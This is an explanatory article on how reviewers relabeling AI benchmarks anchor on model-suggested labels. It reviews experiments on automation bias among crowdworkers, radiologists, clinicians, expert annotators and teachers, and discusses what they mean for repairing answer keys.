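# Anchoring on model-suggested labels when people relabel datasets

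## Relabeling a benchmark with a model's help

Relabeling means reviewing an existing dataset's labels and replacing those that reviewers judge wrong. Researchers use it to repair benchmarks, the fixed tests on which they compare AI models. Each item in a benchmark is a question or task with a key, the answer that counts as correct. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the keys. Some keys are wrong, and checking thousands of them by hand is slow, so teams now run a model over the benchmark, list the items where its answer differs from the key, and ask people to decide. These reviewers often see the model's answer while deciding. Experiments show that people who see a label first tend to choose a final label closer to it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. The corrected keys can therefore include the model's own mistakes.

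In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced errors in benchmark answer keys to mechanical labeling rules, mistakes inherited from older source datasets, and ambiguous items that have no single defensible answer. Developers freeze the keys at release and copy them into later benchmarks, so an error can remain in use after the original dataset is retired.

A few wrong answer keys do little harm while models are weak. On a 100-item test with four wrong keys, a model that scores 50 has 50 misses, and the wrong keys explain at most four of them. A model that answers every item correctly scores 96, and the wrong keys explain all its misses. A model that scores 98 must have earned at least two points for wrong answers that matched the keys. Land found a similar pattern in one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers), which agreed with wrong labels 78%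 of the time, against 38% for its peers. That would fit a model that had been trained on the test or tuned too closely to that benchmark.

Wrong labels can also change how models rank. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied the task of picking which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence, where the best models now score about 95%. At that level, a model marked wrong on a mislabeled item is, in their words, "penalized for being right", and label errors can reverse the order of two models a fraction of a point apart. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of difficult Korean-language questions, places the problem at lower scores. Once scores pass 80%, it says, a gap such as 85% versus 90% probably reflects flaws in the dataset more than ability. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and whether a gap is meaningful on a particular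 benchmark depends on how large it is compared with the share of wrong labels.

### One item, from flag to new key

In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 multiple-choice items, and one of them reads: "You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. On average, how many tails come up first?" The options are 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer is 1, but the answer key has 2 because whoever wrote it counted tosses instead of tails.

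Model X answers 1 to the coin question, where the key is 2, and finishes with 180 points out of 200. The team repairing the benchmark flags every item on which X's answer differs from the key, including this one. A reviewer sees the question, the key, X's answer as the suggested label, and a few lines of X's reasoning. She checks the reasoning, agrees with it and changes the key to 1. When the team rescores all the models, X rises to 181 and overtakes Model Y, which had answered 2 and drops from 181 to 180.

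Suppose instead that the question had asked for the average number of tosses, including the one that lands heads. The key of 2 would then be right. X again answers 1, because its reasoning leaves out the final toss. The reviewer sees the same two numbers and an argument that looks just as tidy, and she accepts it. When the models are scored again, X gains a point and Y loses one, as before. Because the new scores are the same in both cases, someone has to work the problem again to find out that the first change repaired the benchmark and the second damaged it.

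### The three roles of the model

Model X picked the items for review, suggested the answers, and was one of the models scored against the new keys. A team can give these roles to different models, or keep the model out of one of them. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which repairs two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas, proposes using a language model to decide which items people should look at first. The annotators who made the corrections could not see the outputs of the models under evaluation. Philippov and colleagues used a panel of models to pick suspicious items, gave them to three lexicographers who worked independently, and settled each label by a two-out-of-three rule.

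Using one model in all three roles is the hard case because the errors all favor that model. X flagged only items it had been marked wrong on, so the review could raise its score but not lower it. Reviewers never saw items where X's answer matched a wrong key. On each flagged item, the suggestion then pulled the reviewer towards the one answer that would give X the point. The final score might have exposed a bad suggestion, but by then the software was scoring X against the accepted suggestion.

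In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. On four of the six, they reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. The auditors examined the question, the reference solution and the model's responses, and the team then rescored the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Across all six benchmarks, the auditors attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model.

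There is some reason to take this result seriously, because the auditors had to judge the question and its reference solution before they judged the model's answer. Other models also gained, with Claude Fable 5 rising from 47.0% to 75.7% on the same benchmark, though models that make the same mistakes would also gain together. On those four benchmarks the team also dropped flawed questions instead of writing new keys, including 86 out of 202 for Humanity's Last Exam, so the before and after scores cover different questions, as Ansari and colleagues acknowledge. The three roles still coincide, and we can't tell from the size of the rise how much of it came from bad keys, how much from the choice of items and how much from auditors favouring the model.

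### Anchoring, automation bias and justified deference

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic account of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little, so different starting points yield different estimates. In the best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people whose number was 10, and 45 among people whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

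Tversky and Kahneman described numerical estimates, but a reviewer choosing between option B and option C is not adjusting along a scale, so the extension to labels needed its own evidence. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) provided some, using five trained students who labeled the grammar of English sentences. When the students edited the output of a parser (software that analyses sentence structure), their final labels were closer to that output than labels that began with a person were, and this inflated the parser's measured accuracy. The students did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were given.

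That detail separates anchoring from automation bias, which *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". A number from a wheel of fortune can anchor estimates about the United Nations even though nobody thinks the wheel is informative. Automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine and on what the person believes about machines. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical software. Hiding the source of a suggested label may weaken automation bias, but people still see the label and can anchor on it.

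*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition of automation bias that distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system did not prompt them. In relabeling, a reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong suggested label and an error of omission by missing a wrong existing label that the model did not flag.

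Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency about automation to heavy load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in single tasks too, typically diagnosis, where checking the advice is hard. Reviewing a difficult benchmark item is much more like diagnosis than like watching a control panel, so a reviewer may be prone to this bias even with a single item on the screen.

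Deferring to the model is justified when it is right more often than the reviewer would be alone, because the reviewer will then produce better answer keys on average. Goddard and colleagues note that most research on clinical decision support finds better overall performance with the software, even though it introduces new errors. Whether such an aid helps on balance depends largely on how often it is wrong.

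A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right on the flagged items, which is what matters for relabeling. Suppose that 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 keys are wrong, and that a model answers 950 items correctly, including all 30 of those. Its 50 mistakes then fall on items whose keys are right. The model and the key differ on 80 items, and the model is right on 30 of them, or 37.5%. A reviewer who deferred to it because it is "95% accurate" would get most of the flagged items wrong. The benchmark can also be at fault more often than the model. Ansari and colleagues' auditors attributed only 8 of 98 rejected questions from Humanity's Last Exam to model error, though many of the benchmark errors were ambiguous or incomplete questions, and a flaw in the question does not make the model's answer right. Nobody knows before the review how often the model is right on the flagged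 items, which is a good reason not to defer to it.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, give a simple way to count what reviewers do with suggestions. They studied pre-annotation, in which a machine fills in labels before people check them, but the scheme applies to any suggested label. Each suggestion is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it:

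| Reviewer's decision | Suggested label is right | Suggested label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Correct acceptance (C_C) | Undercorrection (I_U) |
| Rejects | Overcorrection (C_O) | Correct rejection (I_C) |

With C for the total number of right suggestions and I for the total number of wrong ones, the two error rates are:

- Undercorrection = I_U / I
- Overcorrection = C_O / C

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her overcorrection rate is 4/80, or 5%, and her undercorrection rate is 8/20, or 40%. She decides correctly 88 times out of 100, which sounds respectable even though she missed two-fifths of the model's errors. A reviewer who accepted everything would decide correctly 80 times out of 100, with an undercorrection rate of 100%. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, undercorrection ranged from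 under a fifth to over two-thirds, depending on the type of error.

A high rate of undercorrection does not prove anchoring or automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistakes without seeing a suggestion. Distinguishing bias from ordinary error requires comparing her with similar reviewers who answered without the suggestion. Lyell and Coiera complain that few studies of automation bias reported whether the effect was statistically significant against such a control. Rejecting a wrong suggestion does not guarantee a correct key either, since the old key may also be wrong.

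### Blind and dependent review

In a blind review, the reviewer answers the item before seeing either the suggested label or the key. In a dependent review, the reviewer sees an earlier label and approves or changes it. Survey statisticians faced the same choice when checking how clerks had coded people's answers, and they call the two methods independent and dependent verification. Beck and colleagues' experiment used dependent review. Participants saw a company's emissions table and a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct.

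Beck and colleagues take from the survey literature four reasons why a person might not correct a wrong label suggested by a model. People try to save effort, they use shortcuts instead of weighing each case, and they are swayed by how much they like or trust the source. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, so an error looks like a decision they have not understood.

Reviewers who never speak to one another are still not independent in this sense if they all see the same suggested label. The suggestion pulls them all in the same direction, and a majority vote among them may only reflect that pull. Beck and colleagues therefore warn that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of labels that started from a shared machine suggestion.

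The existing key can also anchor reviewers, and on a flagged item it biases them against the model's answer. A reviewer who sees only the key may keep it too readily, and if the key is wrong, models that answered correctly lose points. Berzak and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of this bias. Students who reviewed another student's work kept 98.24% of its part-of-speech tags, whereas annotators agreed on 95.65% in a separate experiment that controlled for the parser's influence. The evidence is weak because the first figure comes from learners' essays and the second from newspaper articles.

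When reviewers see both the benchmark's key and the model's suggested label, either one may sway them, and it is risky to assume that the two influences cancel out. Reviewers may defer to the key because it is official. The model's answer may come with a fluent explanation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible but untested concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely. Hiding only the model's answer does not make a review blind, because reviewers can still see the key.

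Even a blind reviewer can anchor on her own first guess. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 in the group that saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently anchored on the first few steps of their own multiplication. A reviewer can make the same kind of error, but it will not systematically favour the model that suggested the label.

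## How often reviewers accept a wrong suggestion

The fullest evidence comes from the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, who decided beforehand which suggestions would be wrong. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people for online tasks, and gave each of them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants marked as correct or incorrect. Scope 3 emissions are those from a company's value chain, excluding its own operations and the electricity it buys.

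The experimenters wrote these figures by hand, without using AI, and modeled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables in an earlier project. Experts had already established the right values, so each wrong figure was a planted error, which is a suggestion that experimenters know is wrong and insert to see how often reviewers accept it.

The team randomly varied three things about each participant's task. About half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". About half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Everyone began with the same three tables, but some participants saw three correct figures in them and the others saw three wrong ones. Because those opening tables were part of the treatment, the team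 scored only the last seven, which contained four planted errors and three correct figures for everyone.

Someone who rejected every figure without reading the tables would have handled four of the seven correctly, or 57%, and someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. Average accuracy was 66% among participants who only had to click and 68% among those who had to type a correction, roughly ten percentage points better than rejecting everything.

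### Errors on the page and errors in the rules

How often participants caught a planted error depended heavily on what was wrong with it:

| What was wrong with the suggested value | Participants who rejected it | Participants who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number, such as confused digits | 82% | 18% |
| Number from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% | about 23% |
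| Number that broke the task's definitions | 31% | 69% |

A participant could catch a misspelled number, or one from the wrong cell, by comparing the claim with the table. The third kind of error took more thought, because a number could come from the right cell and still not meet the instructions. These stayed at the bottom of every screen and required, among other conditions, that a value cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

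The wrong year and the wrong scope were separate kinds of error, so there were four kinds of error and four planted errors. Each kind probably occurred once in the scored tables. If so, participants accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions on average, and the 31% probably comes from a single table. Beck and colleagues name two tables with notably low accuracy, from JetBlue and BlackBerry, and the BlackBerry figure was not a planted error. One hard table is weak evidence for a general rate, although the gap between 31% and 77% is too large to ignore.

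On the BlackBerry table, most participants made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct suggestion. Only 21% accepted it. Recognizing that the value was right required knowing the difference between market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions, two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. People who lacked this knowledge did not simply defer to the AI.

A smaller study with a real model also found that people caught many errors that were visible in the text. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 social science students to sort tweets into four categories: unrelated to government measures against the pandemic, neutral about them, supportive of them or opposed to them. (Jacob Beck, who led the emissions study, is a different researcher.) One group of seven students saw suggestions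 from a German language model that the team had trained on 200 expert-labeled tweets. The model was right 68% of the time on tweets held back from training.

These students changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". A typical example was a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip because the virus called for special "protective measures". The tweet clearly has nothing to do with government policy, but the model had apparently labeled it "comment" because of the word "measures". The students also changed 101 suggestions of "support" to a neutral or unrelated label, and gave a stance to 88 tweets that the model had labeled neutral. In some of those 88, the stance was only implied, for example by a complaint about a colleague who came to the office with flu symptoms.

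The students accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more compliant as they got used to the model. Beck, Lee and colleagues concluded from this and the many corrections that annotators could still think critically about a suggestion. That seems fair, but the study doesn't give an undercorrection rate because the new tweets had no expert labels to compare with. Nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted or how many of their changes replaced a correct label.

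The team also removed one student from a second group, in which the model kept retraining on each student's own labels. This student spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted almost every suggestion. Removing those labels was sensible, but a real review can include someone like that, and the organizers will find out only if they record how long each decision takes. Timing would not have exposed the mistakes in the emissions study. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, and took as long over the judgments they got wrong as over those they got right.

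### Effort, first impressions, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues based their experiment on the four reasons for accepting a shown label that they took from a 2012 paper by Lyberg and others on checking coded survey answers. They drew predictions from three of the reasons. If people save effort, they should reject fewer suggestions when rejecting means more work. If they rely on shortcuts, a run of right or wrong suggestions at the start should affect their later decisions. If liking and trust matter, people who think well of AI should accept more of its errors. They drew no prediction from the fourth reason, the expectation of logic, because they could not observe what participants expected.

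As predicted, participants who had to make the extra effort of typing a replacement value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more planted errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), and unchanged in the regression, which also took account of age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent. The abstract and that of the version Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 both emphasize the accepted errors, so someone who read only the abstract would assume that the extra step made the labels worse.

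*Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's (2025) doctoral dissertation, includes an earlier version of the analysis with the full set of coefficients. They are on a log-odds scale, where zero means no effect. Having to enter a correction lowered overcorrection by 0.239 (standard error 0.070), which is a clear effect. It raised undercorrection by 0.106 (standard error 0.096), which could easily be chance. Both estimates are for participants who were offered no bonus and saw correct figures at the start. The increase in undercorrection was larger among those who could earn a bonus, but that difference was only marginally significant. So having to enter corrections made people reject less, but the evidence that it made them miss more errors is weaker than the abstract suggests.

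Accuracy can hold steady or even rise while people accept more errors, because it depends on how many suggestions are right in the first place. With p for the share of right suggestions:

Accuracy = p × (1 − overcorrection) + (1 − p) × (1 − undercorrection)

Suppose that adding a step to rejecting a suggestion cuts overcorrection by 8 percentage points and raises undercorrection by 3. With three right suggestions out of seven, as in the experiment, accuracy rises by (3 × 8 − 4 × 3) / 7, or about 1.7 points. If only one suggestion in ten were right, the same changes would lower accuracy by 1.9 points. The organizer of a relabeling doesn't know in advance what share of suggestions is right, so can't tell whether making rejection harder will help. Beck and colleagues suggest removing the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting by having one group judge the suggestions and another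 supply the corrected values, though they did not test this.

Starting with three wrong figures rather than three right ones had no detectable effect on how participants handled the remaining seven. This held even after the team excluded people who gave the same answer on all ten tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. A third possibility is that some participants didn't notice the early errors and so had no reason to become suspicious.

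The bonus made no meaningful difference either, just as paying for accuracy had not helped in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The £0.75 bonus may have been too small, and participants may have doubted that they could reach the top 10%. Beck and colleagues also think that people were already trying hard and were limited by the difficulty of the task. The results by type of error fit that explanation, since people would not learn the two methods of accounting for purchased electricity from being offered a bonus.

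Attitudes to AI did correlate with performance. The team asked a separate sample six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, without mentioning any connection to it, and 1,230 of those people later took part. The half who were less favorable to AI rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but they missed fewer planted errors and were more accurate overall. Their advantage depends partly on most of the scored suggestions being wrong, which favors people who tend to reject them. The same tendency could reduce accuracy in a dataset where nearly every suggestion was right.

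According to Beck and colleagues, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The dissertation's figures cast some doubt on this. Participants with above-median enthusiasm for AI had about 38% higher odds of accepting a planted error than those below the median. Each of the three slower quarters of participants had odds 42% to 48% lower than the fastest quarter, and the gap between two of the ethnic groups was even larger. The later analysis divides attitudes into four levels, which may show a larger contrast. The figures for time suggest that people who rush accept more errors, and that working more slowly than a moderate pace helps little. Because attitudes and speed were not assigned, other differences between participants could explain both patterns.

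More than half of the participants never took the attitude survey, and their results resembled those of the AI enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues warn that researchers who build AI systems probably think better of them than most people do, and may therefore overlook errors when they evaluate those systems. This is a conjecture, but it deserves attention in benchmark repair, where the reviewers are often AI researchers.

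People sometimes give machine advice too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too weakly to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same reviewer can overrule good suggestions on items she thinks she understands and barely look at items where the model is confident.

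### Pull or difficulty

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they were unable to include a group without suggestions in the emissions study, so nobody knows how many of the 69% who accepted the suggested value that broke the rules would have copied the same wrong number from the table without it. The experiment also does not separate anchoring from automation bias, because every suggested value carried the words "according to the AI".

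Some of an acceptance rate can come from the difficulty of the items, because a reviewer may make the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test in which the reviewer was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It rechecked 222 items from a system that screens messaging campaigns for prohibited content, all of which an older model had put into the wrong one of three categories. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 81.5% of the items when it saw the old label and on 65.8% when it did not. With only the first condition, the study would have reported that the reviewer accepts four-fifths of wrong labels, although most of those errors would have happened anyway. Showing the label added about 16 percentage points and lowered the share of items that GPT-4.1 got right from 21.6% to 11.3%.

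The researchers also took 219 items that the older model had labeled correctly and attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each. Showing GPT-4.1 this label raised its agreement with the label from 11.4% to 18.7% and lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. These proportions may not hold for human reviewers, but organizers can measure the same effect in people by having some of them work without suggestions.

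The study of German tweets had such a comparison group, but it included too few wrong suggestions to measure how often reviewers accept them. The 60 test tweets came from the same 200 that the team had used to train the fixed model, and the model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of the 60, so only about two were wrong. Students without suggestions agreed with the experts on 71% of the test tweets, and students with the model's suggestions agreed on 91%, which shows that nearly perfect suggestions help untrained students. Students with suggestions also agreed with one another far more (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 against 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement), but some of that agreement came from seeing the same labels.

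Ten tables may be too few for fatigue to set in, and the software did not record the order participants saw them in, so the team could not check whether people accepted more errors towards the end. All the participants were crowdworkers, and trained or professional reviewers might do better.

### When checking makes a wrong answer more convincing

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people time and outside sources to check a model's answers to questions that depend on rules or specialist knowledge. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and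 gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less on wrong answers than on right ones, so the research had some value. Participants often wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer, and took this as a reason to believe it. One gave up on a legal question and accepted the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

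Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so we don't know how often 20 minutes of research alone would have led them to the same wrong answer. Either way, a reviewer who reports that she looked an item up and is now sure of the suggested label may be no more reliable on that item than before. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper about labeling historical documents, summarizes a 2025 experiment in which labels from a language model made annotators more confident and more likely to choose the model's answer, but no faster.

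These experiments suggest that reviewers catch most wrong suggestions that clash with what they can see, such as a number that isn't in the table or a tweet that is plainly about something else. The wrong suggestions they accept fit everything on the screen and fail only under a rule, a definition or a piece of specialist knowledge that the reviewer doesn't have or doesn't apply. On specialist questions like those in Recchia and colleagues' study, reviewers may accept a wrong answer even after searching the web, because they can easily find support for parts of the argument.

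This makes it hard to apply an average acceptance rate from one review to another. In the emissions study, participants accepted about a third of the planted errors overall, but only one of the four kinds of error depended on understanding the rules. A capable model working on a difficult benchmark will presumably make few copying mistakes, so most of its errors should be of this harder kind. If nine out of ten were, and reviewers missed each kind as often as the crowdworkers did, they would accept about 64% of the wrong suggestions. The second version of the coin question, where the model leaves out the final toss, is one of these harder errors because nothing on the reviewer's screen looks out of place.

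## Whether expertise protects reviewers

Crowdworkers and freelancers often accept wrong suggestions because they don't know enough to spot the errors. People who repair benchmarks usually recruit experts, such as the lexicographers who worked for Philippov and colleagues or the physicists who audited questions for Ansari and colleagues. Experts may also trust their own judgment more and machines less. Researchers have run experiments with radiologists, clinicians, teachers and linguists to test whether expertise protects them from anchoring.

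### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Some of the largest drops in accuracy come from breast imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists wrongly believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

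| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which published the study, gives the most experienced group's average experience as more than 15 years. When the suggestion was wrong, these radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still misrated over half of the mammograms. They were also less likely than the inexperienced group to follow a suggestion that put the category too high.

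The table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the drop from about 80% combines what the radiologists gained from right suggestions with what they lost to wrong ones. A radiologist who misrated a mammogram may also have chosen a category other than the one suggested.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a baseline without AI, though it had only nine readers. Each read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a normal widening where a small artery branches off, as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers,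 it was 19 both times.

A simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training helped. In malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of residents early in their training. Residents who had completed a dedicated breast imaging rotation did about as well with misleading estimates as with accurate ones. Lack of skill explained some of the beginners' errors, since they chose the right BI-RADS category in only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI estimates were accurate.

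It isn't clear why very experienced radiologists held steady on the brain scans but not on the mammograms. The most experienced groups were tiny, so the difference could be due to chance. The missing baseline may also make the mammogram result look worse than it was. Or the two tasks may require different kinds of judgment. An experienced reader can recognize a harmless widening, whereas two neighboring BI-RADS categories may both look defensible. Benchmark reviewers face both situations, since some wrong answers contain an error that a specialist can identify and others are only the weaker of two readings.

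### Clinicians with incomplete lists and filled-in screens

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 people with clinical training. All had completed at least two years of medical school, but only four had graduated. They marked the clinical concepts in hospital notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 vocabulary entries. This requires medical knowledge because "MS" in a note can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

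Participants first chose which terms to mark. Five then had to search the vocabulary for every label. The other 13 saw a list of ten recommended labels and could search if none fitted. For seven of those 13, the experimenters removed the correct label from the list for a quarter of the terms with no exact match in the vocabulary.

The software's wrong suggestions did little harm to the clinicians' accuracy. On terms for which the software had never found the right label, clinicians with recommendations searched more than 80% of the time. They got about as many of these terms right (medians of 48% and 49%) as the group without recommendations (52%).

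Participants did much worse on the terms whose correct label the experimenters had removed. The software could normally handle these terms, so participants expected the answer to be on the list. They searched only 73% of the time and got 53% of the terms right, compared with 76% in the other two groups. One person labeled "echo" as ultrasonography, although a search would have turned up echocardiogram. The difficulty of the terms cannot explain the difference of 23 percentage points, because one of the comparison groups had no recommendations. Each group had only five to seven people, but the difference was statistically significant.

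The participants had worked through eight practice passages beforehand and seen the correct answers after each one, which taught them something about the software's weak spots. Reviewers of a benchmark can't practice this way unless the organizers already have some items with reliable answers. Without such practice, reviewers may not know which of the model's answers to check again.

In the second stage, the software marked about three-quarters of the concepts before participants started. These marks were always in the right place, and 85% had the right label. One group also saw 21 marks on passages that should have had none, which the experimenters copied from real mistakes by two existing programs. Participants still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more hesitant to remove or change the improper marks, and they added fewer concepts of their own. In exit surveys, they said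 they had been thorough and did not mention any change in how they worked.

An expert can therefore judge each suggestion well and still miss what the model left out. In relabeling, that might be a second correct option or an undefined term in the question. If she can only choose between the answer key and the model's answer, she may choose correctly and still leave a flawed question in the benchmark. Asking her afterwards whether she checked everything would not help much, given how Levy and colleagues' participants answered.

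### Whether the pull outlasts the suggestions

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) followed experts through several rounds of labeling, some with suggested labels and some without. In the texts, German university students briefly explained how they had diagnosed a fictional patient's illness or a fictional pupil's behavioral problems. Five experts in medicine and four in teaching marked the passages where a student generated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated evidence or drew a conclusion.

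Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts received suggestions from a model. Schulz and colleagues told them to accept a suggestion only if they would have marked the same thing without it. The other two experts in each field never received suggestions. The model was mediocre, with F1 scores of 0.63 in medicine and 0.55 in teaching. F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken passages, and a perfect score is 1.

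Schulz and colleagues looked for bias by measuring how closely each expert's labels agreed with the model's predictions. The experts without suggestions never saw those predictions, so their agreement with the model is a baseline. If the experts with suggestions agree with the model more than that, the suggestions probably influenced their labels. The table gives the difference between the two groups in Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

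| Round | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone saw suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Three rounds with suggestions | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| First round after withdrawal | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Second round after withdrawal | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Between the two rounds after withdrawal, the experts had another round with suggestions, this time from models trained on each person's own earlier labels.

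In both fields, the experts moved towards the model while they could see its suggestions. After the suggestions were withdrawn, the difference vanished in teaching, but some of it remained in medicine. Schulz and colleagues report this contrast without explaining it. The medical experts may have adopted some of the model's labelling patterns, perhaps because the medical model was the better of the two. But the contrast may also be noise. After withdrawal the two fields differed by only 0.04 or 0.05, and they had already differed by 0.05, in the opposite direction, before anyone saw a suggestion. With two or three people in each group, one person's habits could account for either gap. Still, hiding a model's suggestions may not immediately turn an expert who has just spent a week with them into a blind reviewer.

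Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible. They point out that a pair of experts agreed about as well when one had suggestions as when neither did. Compared with their own earlier work, experts with suggestions also sped up more than those without them (35% against 21% in medicine, 20% against 11% in teaching), and they accepted only a little over half of the model's suggestions.

That is a reasonable argument about size, since the model's pull was small beside the experts' ordinary disagreements. But those disagreements were large because the task is hard, and they partly cancel out, unlike the pull of a shared model. Schulz and colleagues settled the final labels by majority vote and discussion, and in medicine the three experts with suggestions could outvote the other two. The study can't establish whether the pull made the labels worse, because an expert can also move towards the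 model by accepting a correct label she would otherwise have missed.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

None of these experiments can separate automation bias from anchoring, because every suggestion came from a machine or seemed to. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied the source and kept the suggestion the same. They preregistered their plan and recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an algorithm had.

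Teachers saw a grade of 5, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. Teachers then gave their own grade, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either version.

| Version | Average error, grade credited to a colleague | Average error, grade credited to an algorithm |
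|---|---|---|
| Harsh (deserved 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient (deserved 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that crediting the overly harsh grade to an algorithm instead of a colleague added 0.30 points of error (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), a 22% increase. They found no significant difference between the two sources when the grade was too lenient.

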